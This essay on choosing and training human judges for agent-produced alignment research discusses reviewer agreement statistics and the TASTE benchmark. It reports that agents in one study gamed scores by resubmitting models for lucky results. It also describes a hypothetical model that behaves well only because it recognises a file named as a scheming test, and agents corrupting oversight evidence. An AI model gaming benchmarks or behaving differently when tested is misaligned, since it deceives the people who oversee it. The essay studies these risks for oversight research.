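# Selecting and training human verifiers for AI-generated alignment research

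## What human verifiers do in automated alignment research

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. A chatbot may instead give way to a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy), state something that conflicts with its own information (deception), or help with a harmful request because it is presented as role-play (a jailbreak). Researchers build tests for such failures, change how models learn to make them rarer, and look inside models for signs of problems. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that people's judgements enter at every stage: people curate the training data, state which answers they prefer, audit the finished system and oversee it while it works.

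AI agents now do a growing part of alignment research. An agent is a program built around a language model that can plan a task, write and run code, read the results and try again, for hours or days, with little help. Automated alignment research is alignment research that such agents largely carry out, and a human verifier is a person who judges what the agents produce or decides what they work on. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Carlsmith gives the usual reason for automating this work, which is that learning to build much more capable systems safely may take a huge amount of labour, possibly in a short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce.

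People and agents divide the work differently as automation advances. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes two stages. In the early stage, people set the targets and broad directions. Agents run experiments against those targets, build test environments and monitor other models for bad behaviour, and people then combine the evidence into a verdict on safety. In the later stage, agents also devise the measures and research programmes, and increasingly draft the verdict. People evaluate the agents' work, give general direction and allocate resources, roughly as a funding body does with its grantees.

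### Anthropic's study of August 2026

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give an example of the early stage in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They set agents to work on ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks, power seeking and hallucination. For each failure, they chose a small open model that showed it and three to five public benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared literature survey, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper before any results existed, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator.

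The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A score of 0 means no change from the original model, and 1 means a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores across the benchmarks, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. On all ten failures, the leading method also beat the original model on another benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

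For a human baseline, 28 researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. All of them had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

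Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The researchers had one attempt and could not revise their idea after seeing how it performed, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck alone would raise it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while also passing a check on general capability. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. In this division, a person chooses or builds the benchmarks, agents search for methods at a scale that humans cannot match, and people refine what the agents find.

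People made many judgments in setting up this search. They chose the failures and wrote the rules on what counted as cheating. Before admitting a benchmark, they also read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by hand, according to the study's blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner). The blog version gives as one reason for choosing this kind of work that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The paper more carefully credits "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", though fallible humans specified these.

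### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Whether a benchmark can replace a human verifier depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria: people can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

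People can judge some fuzzy tasks easily. It is hard to specify what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet people have no trouble recognising one. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because human judgement on them is systematically flawed, so a reviewer's approval does not show that the work is correct. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without good evidence. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

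According to Bowkis and colleagues, alignment researchers have less room to correct mistakes through continued testing than the physicists who abandoned the aether. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they study substitutes such as honesty tests, weaker models, and readings of a model's internal signals. Someone then has to infer from these how the powerful model would behave when it could do serious harm. If that person is too optimistic, a lab may deploy a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake.

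One project usually contains tasks of every kind. In automated red teaming, for example, agents try to provoke bad behaviour from a model. The agent decides which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario and how to read an ambiguous transcript, as well as running the test and logging the outcome. The last two tasks look crisp, but each of the agent's decisions affects how useful the logged outcome is.

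### Four judgements

"Judging the research" covers at least four activities, and a person could be good at one and poor at another.

- Error detection is finding what is wrong in a finished piece of research, such as a bug, a leak of test data or a conclusion that the results do not support.
- Proposal appraisal is judging how good a research proposal is before anyone carries it out.
- Direction-setting is choosing which problems and experiments to spend effort on.
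- Overall assessment is deciding what a whole body of evidence shows, for instance how likely it is that a new model is safe to deploy.

A practical reason to separate these tasks is that each needs a different way to find out whether the verifier was wrong. A tester can plant an error in a manuscript and count the reviewers who find it. Judgments of a proposal can be checked once someone carries it out, as Chen and colleagues did with the human ideas. Direction-setting is harder to score because experiments that nobody ran have no results to compare with. The decisive check on the overall assessment is how the model behaves after deployment, which the assessment is meant to predict. Bowkis and colleagues class both direction-setting and parts of the overall assessment as hard to supervise.

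Appraising proposals is a different task from setting research direction, and confusing the two can lead to misreading Anthropic's study. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a researcher's idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own starting point. The two sets performed about equally well, and Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But people had already fixed the failure, the benchmarks and the model in both sets, which covered the same seven failures. The comparison therefore tests the choice of method within a given problem, not the choice of problem, where research taste would matter most.

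### A proof, a file name and ten papers

Verification is easiest in mathematics, because software can check a formal proof completely. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each logical step. No one could read that much in a day, but Lean's users and maintainers certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions that the proof met: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the exported proof is valid. People used software to check the last three. Dozens of them compiled the library, two independent tools compared the theorem with the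 official statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

People had to check the statement itself. Experts in Lean and number theory had done so when it was already part of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) also explains why the formal theorems express the hypothesis, alongside the output of the machine checks.

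Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, shows what can go wrong. Its example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which asserts that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The lines compile. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A mathematician who reads Lean would spot this quickly. Longer statements are another matter. A recent machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups rests on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the so-called sporadic groups. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had never claimed that it did.)

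So even here a person must still catch some errors, although software has reduced what they have to check from millions of lines to a statement that an expert can often read in full. The remaining check is harder in alignment research. Agents may legitimately raise scores on a deception benchmark, but someone must still judge whether the benchmark measures deception, and there is no expert-vetted library of definitions to settle that.

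The second case is a hypothetical from Bowkis and colleagues. An agent builds a test of whether a model is scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective) and saves it as `scheming_test.py`. The model under test can see the file name, so it may behave well only because it recognises the test. The code runs and the write-up may report the numbers accurately, but good behaviour on this test does not establish that the model is not scheming.

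This is also error detection, and the hard part is noticing the mistake, which then takes seconds to fix. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a name, so a reviewer used to human work has little reason to look for it. Models can also pick up on much subtler clues, including signs of who wrote a text, and such a hint could reach the tested model by a route that no reviewer thinks to inspect. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in agents' work to be concentrated where reviewers miss them, and unfamiliar mistakes like this are one of several reasons they give. The case also shows how a crisp task can hide a fuzzy one, because anyone can confirm that the code runs but deciding whether the experiment is valid takes judgement.

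In the third case, also from Bowkis and colleagues, agents write ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next model is not scheming. Nothing is wrong with any single paper, but all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, and nobody has examined that theory.

Some invented numbers show the size of the problem. Suppose that before reading anything, a verifier thinks scheming as likely as not. Suppose that each experiment always gives a reassuring result if the model is not scheming, and gives one half the time if it is. Ten independent reassuring results would then bring the probability of scheming down to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. Now let there be a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that in this case the experiments reassure whatever the model is like. The probability of scheming after the same ten papers is

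(0.9 × 0.5 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 × 1/1,024 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 9.2%

That is more than ninety times higher. Ten further papers that rest on the same assumption would lower it only to about 9.1%. Reviewers could check all ten papers, correctly find no error in any of them, and still pass along a badly overconfident verdict. To catch this, verifiers have to assess the papers together and ask what would have to be false for all of the results to mislead at once, a question that does not come up when reviewing a single paper. Having an agent pick out the few papers that matter does not help much, since the verifier must then trust the agent's choice.

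Anthropic's study contains an example of the opposite problem, in which results look weaker separately than they do together. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general capability, and all the reported methods passed. But in the blog version's appendix, the score on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, falls for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each fall is within its margin of error, because a check with 200 test prompts would miss most drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. If instruction-following had not changed and the runs were independent, the chance of ten falls out of ten would be roughly 1 in 1,000. The runs shared test questions and some shared a model, so the true odds are less extreme. Still, the pattern looks like a small general loss of capability, and a verifier who checked the runs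 one by one would have passed them all. Chen and colleagues note that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

### Judging the output and judging the process

A verifier can evaluate both an output and the process that produced it, a distinction Carlsmith draws. For example, a reader who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can study the book, or can ask how the professors wrote it and whether people who work that way tend to get things right. Most real evaluation mixes the two. A scientist reviewing a colleague's paper usually has decent evidence that the colleague was trying to do good research and not just to please the reviewer. Such evidence is harder to get for AI agents, so Carlsmith concludes that evaluating their output adequately may also become harder.

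In process evaluation of AI systems, people observe how an agent behaves on tasks where they can check its work well, and try to predict how that behaviour will generalise to tasks where they cannot. Behavioural experiments and tools for reading a model's internal states can help. A scheming agent could corrupt the evidence by behaving well whenever it expected a check.

Anthropic's study used both approaches. For the process checks, a monitoring system read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). In 26 of the 39, an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope that random variation would give a higher score. One agent wrote that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Telling a lucky resubmission from a real improvement requires the record of how the score came about, because the two look identical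 on a leaderboard. These results offer limited reassurance, since the monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and Chen and colleagues say that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The amount of human judgement needed depends on the type of research, which Carlsmith sorts into three domains. In "number-go-up" research, the main question is whether a quantitative measure improved, and Anthropic's study comes close to this. In normal science, such as biology or physics, people also have to judge whether an experiment was informative and which explanation fits the data. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle the questions, so people can only think and argue. Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as normal science and is hopeful that people can evaluate it, because humans have a good record of telling sound work from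 unsound in that domain. Threat models, overall strategies and safety cases look more conceptual, and humans have a much weaker record of evaluating conceptual work.

Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic than Carlsmith because they think experiments can settle less. Carlsmith compares an empirical result in alignment to one in biology, which researchers can interpret differently but can also test further. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody can safely run the most important further test, which is to let a powerful model act in earnest. Anthropic's study does not resolve this disagreement. Its agents worked on failures that already had benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues say that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Even so, Carlsmith's overall assessment is closer to that of Bowkis and colleagues than the tone of the two accounts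 suggests. Carlsmith also accepts that a safety case for an automated researcher is at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

Bowkis and colleagues consider choosing and training judges carefully as one remedy, but they doubt that it will be enough, since human judgement has fundamental limits. They put more hope in methods that use AI systems to help break a hard question into easier ones. Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the model that a lab wants to release. People have to answer these questions, and the methods work only as well as their answers.

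### Why timing matters

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that structural barriers are the main constraint on alignment research and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes what it calls the "big" claim, that the capability of AI systems is what limits alignment research, so progress on safety will grow along with the risks. Some researchers and forecasters have inferred from this claim that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of six to twelve months. People who can judge research are plausibly part of this institutional capacity. A more capable model does not increase their number, though it may take over some of their work, as Anthropic's monitors did.

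Agents are quickly taking on more research. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers AI research and development in general, not just alignment. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on those measurements, Claude led about 26% of this work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading here means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude models assigned the ratings, so the exact level is open to doubt, but such a steep rise in six months is harder to attribute to rating error.

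According to the same report, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of them, those with the highest priority, go to a person. These reviews concern how agents behave, not whether their research is sound, but both kinds of review take people's time. Developing expertise takes longer than scheduling that time. The researchers in Anthropic's human baseline had spent an average of 2.5 years in the field. If the forecasters are right about a window of six to twelve months, a lab that waits for the window to open before training verifiers will start too late.

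## How often expert judges agree

A lab can start assessing its human verifiers by giving two of them the same work and comparing their verdicts, which does not require knowing the right answer. Their rate of agreement also sets an upper limit on their average accuracy, because when two judges give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. If they agree on 60% of such questions, their average accuracy is at most 80%, which they reach only if they are right every time they agree.

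### Three measures

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It is easy to read but misleads when one verdict is much more common than the other. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) compared an AI reviewer with past decisions by the International Conference on Learning Representations in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. On their sample of papers from 2017 to 2024, rejecting every paper would have matched the conference's decisions 65% of the time.

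Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts, and p_e is the share that would match if each judge kept their usual mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Two judges who each accept 90% of papers would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

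For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items:

ICC = σ²(items) / (σ²(items) + σ²(noise))

Noise is anything that makes two judges score the same item differently. The ICC can be low because the judges disagree a lot, or because the items are so alike that even small disagreements are large compared with the differences between them. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated 21 AI-generated analyses on a seven-point scale. Their overall scores differed by only 0.67 points on average, but the ICC was −0.15. The estimate can fall below zero in a small sample when the items hardly differ. The experts' average disagreement was also larger than the 0.39-point difference between the two kinds of AI system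 that the study compared.

### Agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.12

Percentage agreement and kappa can differ very widely. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms were by the journals' human reviewers and some by three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. On 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently did the same.

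| Question | Who wrote the criticism | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | Human | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Is it correct? | AI | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | Human | 60.2% | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | AI | 59.3% | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Is the evidence sufficient? | Human | 83.9% | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| Is the evidence sufficient? | AI | 94.3% | 0.29 | 0.94 |

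Take the first row. Putting 84.7% and 0.12 into the formula for kappa gives a chance agreement of about 83%, which is what two scientists would produce if each called about 90% of the criticisms correct. Out of 100 criticisms, each scientist would then mark about ten as wrong, but only about two of those would be the same ones. So when one scientist thought a human reviewer had made a mistake, the second agreed only about one time in five. The same calculation for the AI models' criticisms gives slightly more than half. (The one-in-five figure rests on roughly 11 criticisms that both scientists marked as wrong, so it is imprecise.)

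The last column shows Gwet's AC1, which replaces kappa's estimate of chance agreement with one that shrinks as verdicts become more lopsided. When judges approve 90% of items, chance agreement is 18% under AC1 and 82% under kappa. Kim and colleagues use AC1 as their main measure because kappa can drop sharply when nearly all verdicts are the same. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) contains an extreme case of this "kappa paradox". Reviewers asked whether answers were free of hallucinations gave the same verdict on 74% of them, but a version of kappa for several judges was negative.

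The measure to trust depends on what the verdicts are for. The 85% figure is reassuring for an editor who wants to know whether reviewers' criticisms are mostly sound. But a human verifier is there largely to catch the occasional bad item, and two experts hardly agreed on which items were bad. Kappa seems the better guide for this purpose, even though it looks harsh.

Agreement also tends to fall as the question gets broader. Kim's scientists agreed more often about correctness than about significance. In *Curated retrieval*, AC1 was 0.83 on whether an answer had the appropriate scope but 0.29 on whether it was fit to publish. Both figures are rough because few answers had more than one reviewer. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) studied a task closer to a human verifier's work. AI systems ran 160 analyses of four research questions and reached opposing conclusions. Three experts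 then checked each of 40 analyses for major methodological errors. The experts passed most of these analyses, including some on both sides of each question, and the average AC1 between pairs of experts was 0.30.

All these figures describe judges who were looking at the same thing. Experts overlap much less when they have to find problems themselves. Kim and colleagues estimated that a second human reviewer of the same paper raised only 25.8% of the first reviewer's criticisms. Scientists usually accept a criticism when they see it, but would seldom have thought of it themselves. A lab should therefore expect much more agreement when it asks verifiers whether a given flaw is real than when it asks them what is wrong, and error detection mostly involves the second question.

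Noisy verdicts can still support a sound comparison between groups. In the same study, 60.0% of the criticisms by GPT-5.2 were correct, highly significant and well evidenced, compared with 48.2% of those by the best human reviewer of each paper. Random disagreement about single criticisms largely cancels out over 82 papers, but this doesn't help someone who has to decide about one project.

### Journals, grant panels and conferences

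*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 70 agreement coefficients from 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean ICC was 0.34 and the mean kappa was 0.17. Agreement was lower in studies with more manuscripts and in studies that described the reviewers' rating system. Bornmann and colleagues conclude that studies reporting high agreement are less credible than those reporting low agreement. If so, the true mean ICC may be lower than 0.34.

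Reviewers seem to agree even less about grant applications. Pier and colleagues replicated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with experienced reviewers and real applications. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), they compared the ratings and written critiques that 43 reviewers gave to 25 applications, and found no agreement on quality in either. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. Agreement was probably low partly because the applications were fairly similar in quality, which lowers an ICC, as in Yao's study. But funders also have to choose between similar applications, since the weak ones are easy to reject.

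In an earlier (2017) paper from the same project, Pier and colleagues studied four panels of reviewers that discussed and scored the same applications. After discussion, members of a panel agreed more with each other, but different panels agreed less. Each panel had apparently settled on its own standard. So a lab that measures agreement only among people who have talked to each other may be measuring how well they persuaded each other.

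The best-known experiments on whole committees come from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers sent roughly 10% of submissions to two separate committees. According to Kim and colleagues, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021).

Yamada and colleagues list figures for the 2021 experiment that imply the committees accepted somewhat over a quarter of papers and made the same decision on 73%. Two committees that accepted papers at random at that rate would agree on about 61%, and each would reject roughly 73% of what the other accepted. The real committees did clearly better, but their agreement was only about a third of the way from chance to perfect (a kappa of about 0.3). Individual reviewers probably agree less, because a committee's decision already draws on several reviewers.

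### How many reviewers a reliable verdict takes

If single judges are noisy, the obvious remedy is to average several. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k judges, where r is the reliability of one:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Reliability here means the correlation to expect between one panel's average scores and those of another panel of the same size. With r = 0.34, the mean from Bornmann's meta-analysis, a typical set of three reviewers reaches 0.61. Solving for k gives the number of judges needed for a target R:

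k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

| Reliability of one judge | Judges needed for 0.7 | Judges needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 12 | 44 |
| 0.34 | 5 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 4 |

(The first row treats the mean kappa as a reliability, which is approximately right for yes-or-no verdicts.)

Five reviewers per project may be feasible, but eighteen are not. Kim's scientists took about three hours to rate the reviews of one paper, and at that pace eighteen people would spend 54 hours in total on one item. In the table, raising the reliability of one judge from 0.34 to 0.50 halves the number of judges needed to reach a panel reliability of 0.9. Selecting or training verifiers could therefore save a lot of expert time even if individual judges were only moderately more reliable.

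The formula assumes that the judges are equally reliable and that their errors are independent. If they all misread the same ambiguous sentence, adding more judges does not help.

### TASTE

The most direct evidence on alignment research comes from *TASTE*, a study by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. They wanted to benchmark how well AI models judge research proposals, so they needed human judgements to serve as the answers.

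Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote the proposals. It read 93 human-written proposals, worked out questions that might have motivated them, and drafted 80 new proposals for each question. An AI grader cut these to 20, and an agent then picked three, favouring drafts that resembled the human-written ones. After some polishing, this left 135 proposals of 200 to 250 words each, across 45 questions. The proposals covered areas such as AI control (keeping an AI system safe even if it is trying to cause harm) and scalable oversight (supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors).

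Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then judged the proposals, four to each question. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for five questions, or about six minutes per proposal. The four researchers then split into two pairs, and each pair spent an hour discussing its disagreements over the five questions before revising its scores.

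To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair at the same stage. This is a good design in light of Pier's panels, because no one was compared with a person they had argued with or given way to. The table shows how often researchers agreed on which of two proposals for the same question was better, with the number of comparisons in brackets. Guessing would produce 50% agreement.

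| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| All | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

The headline result is a rise in agreement from 53%, for all judgements before discussion, to 68%, for confident judgements after it. But discussion alone did not raise agreement, which fell from 53% to 49% over all judgements. Among confident judgements it rose by nine points, but with so few comparisons chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The table does support the claim that outsiders are more likely to share a judgement held with strong confidence after a discussion. Perhaps an opinion that a researcher still holds strongly after an hour of challenge is more robust, and a researcher who still reports medium confidence has learned that the case is contested. Only 65 of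 the 353 comparisons after discussion involved strong confidence, though.

Six minutes per proposal may also have been too little time. Two rounds of selection had made agreement harder by removing most of the weak drafts, which left the researchers comparing proposals of fairly similar quality. They would surely have agreed more about a random sample of all the drafts. Still, a lab would filter its agents' ideas in the same way before showing them to anyone, so the low agreement figure is probably the relevant one.

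#### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the disagreements by cause:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% |
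| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading, confusing text, unclear instructions and unknown earlier work add up to 37%. A lab could reduce all of these with clearer writing, a literature search and more time. The top two causes add up to 44% and are harder to address. Two researchers who have read a proposal carefully can still expect different things of future AI systems, and an hour of discussion will not settle who is right. Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals from their own narrower fields, which should help with differences in factual expectations but probably less with differences over what matters.

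#### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals if one researcher had scored them at least two points apart and was strongly confident about them after discussion. The two proposals could come from different questions, since all the proposals were scored on the same scale. This gave 166 pairs, but a single proposal appeared in 40 of them. Capping each proposal at ten appearances left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 of the 135 proposals.

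Agreement was higher when the gap in scores was larger. Among confident judgements about proposals for the same question, agreement rose from 68% to 83% when only comparisons with a gap of at least two points were counted, but fewer than 20 comparisons remained.

In many of the 92 pairs of proposals, nobody outside the original pair of researchers had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore estimated human agreement by drawing a score for each proposal at random from the researchers in the other pair and checking whether the same proposal came out ahead. It did 77% of the time, excluding seven pairs that ended in ties. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Dropping different pairs to meet the cap gave agreement of between 70% and 82%.

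The best AI model in August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of pairs. Most other models were close to chance, and the margin of error for each was about ten points. Fable 5 did much better on proposals written for different questions, where it reached 69%. Together these two figures imply that it matched the researchers on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs written for the same question, which is well below guessing. Baig and colleagues trace much of this weakness to an instruction the models failed to follow. The rubric told judges to ignore how well a proposal answered the question, but the models kept rewarding it, and without the question in view their accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. So part of the gap between models and researchers reflects a fixable habit. (On a different test, in which experimental results decide the score, Sherburn (2026),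 in *TasteVal*, found that the best model beat the expert baseline.)

### Rating arguments

Some alignment work consists of arguments that no experiment can settle. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tried to get reliable judgements of such arguments in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They reasoned that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about whether a particular objection to it is good. They collected 951 critiques of short texts on AI safety, decision theory, ethics and other subjects. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions: how central the point it attacked was, how strongly it countered that point, correctness, clarity, irrelevant material, focus on a single issue, and overall quality.

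One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A first critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Another critique objects that the second premise brings in the "ought", since it implies that whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks people ought to do, they ought to do. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. They needed no agreed theory of ethics for this. (Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9.)

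Four to six people rated the same 52 critiques without seeing each other's scores. They then spent seven to eight hours in discussion, with instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues measured disagreement with a weighted average of the differences in scores, where 0 is a perfect match. The raters' initial scores were 0.081 to 0.127 away from the group's final average, and their final scores were 0.058 to 0.069 away. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.169 away. Only three large disagreements remained after the discussion. Most of the others had come from different readings of a text or different views of how much detail a critique needs. The raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on its conclusion.

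Much of the improvement may have been possible without discussion. Before the meetings, the main rater rechecked most of her own scores, and this alone cut the gap between her scores and the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult AI ratings as she did so, but thought they helped little compared with rechecking. These figures understate the gap somewhat, because the final average includes her own final score. Even so, rechecking takes far less time than an eight-hour meeting, and a lab could try it first.

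*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version with 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the disagreement among raters that a perfect judge would score about 85.

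These results look far better than TASTE's, but the two are hard to compare. Cooper's critiques range from hopeless to excellent, and many of the hopeless ones came from AI models, so judges could agree on many easy cases, whereas TASTE's proposals had been through two rounds of selection. Cooper's raters worked from a detailed rubric that members of their own group had written, and everyone who rated the shared critiques took part in the same discussion. Unlike in TASTE, where the opposing pairs checked the final scores, no separate group did so. In the middle of the scale, even this group occasionally found no concrete reason for differences of less than 0.3.

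### From agreement to quality

TASTE's filter rightly discards some judgements, such as preferences based on misreading a proposal. But it also removes most cases in which researchers were unsure or saw little difference, and human verifiers will spend much of their time on those. Someone who does well on the 92 pairs can recognise a difference that looked large and obvious to another researcher, but their ability to judge closer cases remains unknown.

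Some contested pairs remain after filtering. The filter uses one researcher's confidence and scores, and the other researchers still preferred the opposite proposal about 23% of the time. On those pairs, the benchmark treats the first researcher's opinion as correct, so it may mark a verifier's correct judgment as wrong.

Another reason agreement is a poor guide to accuracy is that judges who are usually wrong can agree as often as judges who are usually right. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each judge independently picks it with probability a. Two judges then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Judges who are right 87% of the time would agree about 77% of the time, but so would judges who are right 13% of the time. The second possibility is far-fetched in most fields, but less so for at least some kinds of proposal in hard-to-supervise tasks, where human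 judgement is systematically flawed.

Adding judges to a panel does not remove a bias that all the judges share. Suppose that scores vary for three reasons: the real quality of the work (with a variance of 1), a preference unrelated to quality that all judges share (also 1), and each judge's own random error (4). The reliability of one judge is then (1 + 1) / 6, or 0.33, which is about what Bornmann and colleagues found for journals. Eighteen such judges reach a reliability of 0.9, but their average score correlates with real quality at only 0.67, and adding more judges could not raise that correlation above 0.71. Without the shared preference, a panel with the same reliability would reach a correlation of 0.95. Now suppose a training course triples the variance of the shared preference. The reliability of one judge rises to 0.5 while the correlation with real quality falls from 0.41 to 0.35,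 so a lab that tracked only agreement would wrongly conclude that the course had worked.

Shared preferences could have influenced the judgments in TASTE in several ways. The agent that chose the proposals favoured those resembling projects from Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. The rubric described a top-scoring idea as one that would make a good post on Anthropic's alignment blog. It also required preferences that "an experienced AI alignment researcher in that domain would agree with", which is close to requiring the researchers to predict each other's answers. These choices were reasonable for a benchmark that needed consistent answers. But they mean a researcher with a sound but unusual view of which problems matter could easily score below 77%.

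## Whether expert judgements turn out to be right

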